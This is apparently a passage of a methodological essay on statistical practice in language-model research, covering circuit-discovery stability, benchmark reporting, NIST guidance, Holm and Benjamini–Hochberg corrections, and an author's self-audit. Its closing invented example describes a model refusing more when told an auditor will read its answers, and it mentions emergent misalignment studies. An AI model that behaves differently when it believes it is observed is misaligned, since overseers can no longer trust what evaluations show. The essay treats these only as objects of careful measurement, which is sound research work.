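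The choice of method can matter more than the data. In Llama-Instruct on the recipient task, two variants of the method found circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one connection, though both circuits had an error of 0.69. But some connections recur. Across 330 circuits found with varied settings for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

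Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap data sets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8, and only one of the eight combinations in the table meets that threshold under the bootstrap. They also recommend justifying the settings, trying others, and varying the strength of the intervention. A high overlap means that a search keeps finding the same connections, but the measured effects of those connections could still be too large.

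### Different circuits for different wordings

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance arises when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind, and rephrasing variance arises when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much a single circuit's ability to reproduce the model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt.

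To reduce resampling variance, Wu and colleagues change how the search scores a connection. The usual method moves the input from a contrasting prompt to the original in small steps and measures how sensitive the output is to the connection's activity at each step. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activity. The new method, CEAP, multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the change during that step and adds up the results. Suppose the activity rises by 9 in one step and by 1 in the next, with sensitivities of 1 and 5. The usual score is 3 × 10 = 30, although most of the change happened while the sensitivity was low. The CEAP score is 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14.

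The researchers tested both methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models with the same three kinds of task. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped more across samples than the usual method's, or about as much, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. Part of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it without collecting more prompts.

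Even with a better score, rephrasing a prompt can change the circuit found. Wu and colleagues also identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates. On the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A circuit based on the average over all the prompts would mix the two groups' circuits, diluting each, and its content would depend on how many prompts came from each group.

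Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing. Their finding does not necessarily conflict with this result, because they did not paraphrase the verb task and they compared circuits based on averages over whole data sets. Those averages can stay similar even when the model uses different circuits for individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless ways. This is a strong conclusion to draw from simple tasks and small models, but the results do support resampling by template, as Dahiya and Blondin did with their nested bootstrap.

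Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance largely benign. They measure how badly a circuit matches the model on a prompt by

unfaithfulness = |1 − change produced by the circuit / change produced by the full model|,

where the change is the difference in output between the original and the contrasting prompt. If the full model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.40, the unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the gap is still 0.10, but the unfaithfulness is 10. In one template, most prompts had low values but one reached about 20. Across the prompts, the highest values usually occurred where the full model's output barely changed, and the actual gap tended to be smaller there.

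This explanation of the extreme values is convincing, and it means that a single prompt can distort an average. If nine prompts have an unfaithfulness of 0.2 and one has 10, the average is 1.18, which makes a reasonable circuit look useless. Comparing the total change produced by the circuit with the total produced by the model gives 0.18 in this example. But the explanation only concerns how well a circuit fits individual prompts, so it doesn't show that it's harmless for a connection's importance to vary between prompts or for the circuit to change with the wording.

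### Keeping only the components that recur

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that works with any search method. They delete each example in the data set with a fixed probability, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if the search includes it in more than a set share of the runs, such as 95%, after allowing for uncertainty in the observed share.

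The procedure comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep or exclude a component would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the data set, where

r = log(1.5 − required share) / log(probability of deletion), rounded down.

With a required share of 95% and a 60% probability of deletion, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. The largest r that Anani and colleagues report is 59, which requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run. Deleting that many is feasible only with a large data set.

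The method was tested on image models and on GPT-2 small. On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38 to 75% fewer connections. On a shifted version of the hardest task, the certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits of almost the same size. These results suggest that many of the unstable connections were unnecessary.

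The gains may be somewhat overstated. For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues tuned the probability of deletion and the required share for each task and reported the best configuration. They reported both kinds of circuit at their most accurate size, but the certified circuits had more settings to choose from. If they chose the settings on the same prompts they used to measure the reported accuracy, the comparison favours the certified circuits.

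The guarantee also covers far fewer edits than a new sample of prompts would require. Replacing a data set of 1,000 prompts takes up to 1,000 edits, and adding a template with 100 prompts takes 100. The guarantee applies only to which components the procedure selects, so a search with a systematic error could select the wrong ones every time. Researchers still have to measure the selected components' effect on prompts that weren't used in the search.

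## What papers report, and which practices guard against overstatement

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189 papers, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers. Agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.524 across 30 questions, which on a yes-or-no question would mean that two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The 16% is therefore rough, but errors of that size would not make it a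 majority.

Later papers sometimes quote the 16% figure loosely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that only 16% report any statistics, but that figure counts only statistics used to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) keeps the original wording and adds that the figure doesn't mean all reported differences are noise. The figure also excludes anything after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

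The 16% figure doesn't measure exploratory selection, since it would include a paper with error bars on hand-picked prompts but exclude one with a large random sample and no error bars. The review's questions about sampling are more relevant. Only 7.0% of the papers relied entirely on random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data and another 27.0% did so in part. But these categories describe where the items came from, not whether researchers had seen any models' answers when they chose them.

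Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) reports that error bars have become more common in charts published by AI developers. But most extend only one standard error either way, which gives about 68% coverage, and many have no clear label. The post draws on a collection of examples rather than a systematic count.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible sources released per-item results for the tasks in question, and only three released them for other tasks. Without these results, which would take up a few megabytes, outsiders cannot calculate a paired difference or a clustered standard error.

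### Guidance from public bodies

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Each needs its own interval, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The two intervals for the eight questions on emergent misalignment differ in the same way, since one covers new answers to those questions and the other covers new questions.

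NIST also recommends mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and separate the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. NIST applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one of word problems about tables and one of logical fallacies. Results on the word problems varied more from question to question. Results on the fallacies varied more between attempts at the same question, so extra answers per question would help more there. Mixed models can give narrower intervals, but they need more assumptions, which NIST asks evaluators to disclose.

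A separate NIST document, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers the whole process of running a benchmark, including analysis and reporting. NIST released it as a draft for public comment in January 2026, and following it is voluntary.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to divide their items into three sets: two to five items for free experimentation, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final result. It also advises them not to look at the final set during tuning and to record which settings they tried and discarded.

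These proportions suit a project with much to tune but are less suitable for measuring a small effect. In the earlier example, a final set of 250 prompts would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the true gain of 4 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of a set matters more. Its document excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which include most studies of refusals and misalignment, but the reason for separating the sets also applies to those evaluations.

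### Fixing the prompts and the analysis in advance

A confirmation set removes selection bias and fitting if researchers set it aside before looking at any results and use it only once. Huang did this with half of the prompts in the study of attention heads. Prompts from the same template have to stay on the same side of the split. If researchers adjust the judge after a disappointing result and use the set again, it has become part of the exploration.

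Chance error remains, and the sample-size formula gives the set size needed to keep it small. Errors from a faulty judge or an unusual training run also remain, as does dilution if both sets come from the same narrow source.

Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing the outcome, the exclusions or the threshold for success after seeing which choice looks best. Jonnalagadda's rule for the Qwen3 replication set such a threshold in advance. A pre-registered method can still be poor, as Lee's interval from redrawn tasks showed. The best response then is to report both the planned analysis and the better one, with the reason for the difference.

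### Showing how the estimate arose

Reporting the exploratory and full-set estimates side by side shows how much the effect shrank, but not whether selection, dilution or chance caused the shrinkage. The full set often contains the exploratory prompts, so it also helps to report the effect on the remaining prompts. Suppose an effect is 30 points on 20 prompts and 6 points on all 400, including those 20. On the other 380, it is (400 × 6 − 20 × 30)/380, or about 4.7 points. This figure doesn't reuse the exploratory results, but it leaves out the kind of prompt that seemed special. Estimating the effect on the whole mixture without reusing those results also requires new prompts of that kind.

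If a paper states how researchers chose the subset, and from how many candidates, readers can judge how much the winner's curse may have inflated the effect, although the disclosure doesn't remove any error by itself. An effect of two standard errors deserves attention if researchers tested only one category of prompts, but if they tested 20 and reported the largest effect, noise alone would typically produce one about that large. The count of candidates should include discarded wordings, models and scoring rules, so the network's advice to keep records matters even for informal work.

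When a paper names the resampling unit, readers know which kind of repetition an interval describes. Arawjo's post quotes a label from Anthropic: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." This suggests that the bars reflect new answers to the same problems, but it leaves unclear whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. A complete label gives the unit, the number of units, the method and the confidence level. Even then, an interval from a few uneven groups can be badly wrong. The ChainCheck rule on the effective number of groups is meant to detect this problem. Based on his simulations, Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and his software gives no statistics for fewer than 15.

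Researchers can label analyses they did not plan in advance as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) names its primary tests and corrects them as a group for multiple comparisons, then reports uncorrected p-values for the secondary tests and calls them exploratory. The secondary effects may be just as inflated with the label, but readers know which results still need to be tested. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) proposes that benchmark auditors also publish a dated list of the defects found during the audit, with the results each defect affected and what readers would have believed if it had been missed. The proposal is based on one case study with two models and five benchmarks.

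None of these practices corrects a biased judge. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form calculates

corrected average = average judge score on all responses + average of (human score − judge score) on a labelled sample.

A judge's scores still need to be corrected with human labels even when the judge agrees closely with humans. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, Arawjo found the greatest risk of false positives where agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small systematic bias looks significant when a judge has little random error. The correction also adds uncertainty. If people label 100 prompts under both conditions and their labels change the paired difference on five of them, the correction alone has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

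### Correcting for several tests

With three independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 14%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each test. Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection and finds at least as many real effects. To use it, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a threshold that becomes less strict at each step. They stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold and treat that result and all later ones as not significant.

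| p-value | Threshold | Result | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant | 3 × 0.004 = 0.012 |
| 0.020 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Significant | 2 × 0.020 = 0.040 |
| 0.060 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | Not significant | 0.060 |

The second result would not have been significant under the Bonferroni correction, because its p-value of 0.020 is above the threshold of 0.0167. If that p-value had been 0.030, Holm's method would have stopped there, and even a third p-value of 0.045 would not have counted as significant.

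The method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tests are correlated. Suppose k of the effects are truly zero. When the procedure reaches the first of their p-values, at least k p-values remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k true-zero effects to have a p-value below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%. When tests are strongly correlated, as when many models answer the same items, the method is stricter than necessary, and Arawjo warns against overly conservative corrections in such cases.

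*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It is more lenient than Holm's method. With p-values of 0.004, 0.030 and 0.045, it would count all three results as significant, while Holm's would count only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening study that will test its findings again.

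Either correction is valid only if it counts every test. If the three p-values in the table were the smallest of 20, the first threshold would be 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and none would pass Holm's method. Correction also doesn't shrink the estimates. With a standard error of 4 points, passing the first of Holm's three thresholds takes a measured effect of at least 9.6 points, compared with 7.8 without correction, so significant results are exaggerated even more.

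### An author checks his own ranking

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, September 2026) audits Sarkar's own evaluation. He had asked language models to break prompts into lists of labelled parts, such as rules and conditions, and measured whether repeated calls with the same prompt gave the same list. The main table ranked eight models by average overlap between runs, from 0.96 to 0.39. It used 22 prompts with two to five runs each, and Sarkar had saved 293 of the raw outputs.

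To test the ranking, he redrew the prompts 10,000 times, each time scoring every model on the same prompts and ranking the models again. The last-ranked model kept its place in 99% of the usable redraws and the one above it in 86%. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27 to 48%. The data therefore show which model is least consistent, but not which is most consistent.

The bootstrap may even overstate the lead of the first-placed model, which had usable results on only three prompts, while the second had results on all 22. Resampling cannot show how the first would do on the other 19, so 68% is not a reliable measure of its lead. Comparing models on shared prompts is better, as Sarkar did for the last-placed model and a smaller version of it. On 18 shared prompts, the larger model's overlap was 0.38 lower (p = 0.005). This is the smallest p-value of the three comparisons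 he considered within model families, and it would pass Holm's correction for those three. He did not correct for all 28 possible pairs in the table, for which the strictest threshold would be 0.0018.

Other conclusions changed because of choices he had not recorded. He had tested some combinations of model and prompt more than once and kept the results from the run with the larger time budget. Keeping the earliest results instead changed four of the eight rows and lowered the share of combinations with identical lists in every run from 27.6% to 20.5%. His first attempt at this check found only one changed row because he had replaced a single row instead of applying the rule throughout. In another analysis, the documentation described a tolerance as relative, but the code treated it as absolute. Depending on the reading, either 80 or 50 of the 98 cases counted as stable.

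Sarkar also withdrew a claim that models from two companies were inaccessible. The leading explanation is his own program's 60-second time limit, but he could not confirm this because the provider had since retired those models. The provider had also retired four of the eight ranked models within ten weeks of the measurements.

Of the seven claims and assumptions Sarkar lists, only the one about the last-placed model remains strongly supported. He notes that this does not estimate how often evaluations fail, because he chose the study and the claims. The audit also had no new set of prompts, so it could reveal unstable results but could not measure selection bias. Still, most of the checks needed only saved outputs and a second look at the code, though readers of the 16 sources on compressed models could not have done the same.

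### Objections to stricter practice

Confirmation takes compute and prompts, and some evaluators have little of either. The international network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. Part of the answer is that researchers need to confirm only the results they intend to emphasise, and confirming a large effect takes few prompts. The easiest safeguards (counting the candidates, naming the unit and releasing results for each item) need no new data. A team that lacks the resources to confirm a result can still publish it as exploratory.

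Public prompts may also leak into training data, so a later model may score well because it has already seen them. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping a held-out set for this reason, and the network suggests keeping questions or answers private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a news report from July 2026, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. But outsiders can't inspect private prompts. For a single study, researchers can avoid both problems by writing new prompts, using them once and publishing them with the results. Leakage after publication can't affect the original test, though later replications will need new prompts.

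Leakage matters most when comparing models with different training data. If one model answers the same prompts under two instructions, any leakage is the same in both conditions. Leakage may still change the measured effect, for example because memorised answers leave no room for improvement.

Pre-registration can be too loose to constrain anything. A plan to "compare refusal rates" does not specify the judge, the exclusions or the resampling unit, and the tolerance in Sarkar's study shows how much one ambiguous word can matter. A useful plan includes the analysis code, tested on made-up data, and the result that would count as failure. The network's definition goes further by requiring evaluators to draft the report of results before they start work with the model. Drafting the report makes a vague plan obvious, because even an empty results table needs a unit and a sample size.

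The most serious objection to strict rules is that they discourage discovery. Stricter thresholds inevitably miss more real effects. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect before correction has only about a 66% chance under the strictest of three Holm thresholds and 41% under the strictest of 20. When the possible harm is severe, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm, and a strict threshold could be the wrong choice. But researchers can keep the number of primary tests small and explore everything else freely, because the rules apply to what they claim afterwards. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through striking answers to a few questions, and none of the safeguards described here would have prevented anyone from examining or publishing those answers.

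### One result, reported twice

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model refuses more requests when a note says that an auditor will read its answers. All the numbers here are invented. The first report reads:

A model became more cautious when told that an auditor would read its answers. Its refusal rate rose from 30% to 50% (95% interval for the increase: 6 to 34 percentage points).

Every number is correct. But the report leaves out that there were 40 prompts from four templates, all on topics that models often refuse, and that this was the best of six wordings. The interval treats the prompts as independent and ignores the choice of wording. A sound report of the same project, after a confirmation, could read:

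> A note about an auditor raised refusals by 6.0 percentage points, from 24.0% to 30.0%, on 600 prompts that we had not used to develop it (95% interval: 1.5 to 10.5, with standard errors clustered by 60 templates and a t multiplier). The model refused 66 prompts only with the note and 30 only without it. We chose the wording from six candidates in a pilot with 40 prompts from four other templates about weapons and hacking, where the best wording raised refusals by 20 points. Before the main test, we fixed the wording, the judge and the analysis in a dated plan. Over all 640 prompts, including the pilot, the increase was 6.9 points. We planned three tests. After Holm's correction, the effect on refusals was significant (p = 0.009, adjusted 0.027), but the effects on answer length (p = 0.034, adjusted 0.068) and factual accuracy (p = 0.41) were not. In an exploratory analysis, refusals rose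 by 11 points on 80 medical prompts, a category we chose after seeing the results. We tested one version of one model, with one answer per prompt and one judge, so the interval does not cover variation in any of these. We have released the results for every prompt, including those for the five discarded wordings.

An abstract has room for only part of this, but it should give the 6.0 points with the interval and mention the 600 new prompts and 60 templates. If it mentions the 20 points, it should identify them as the best of six pilot results.
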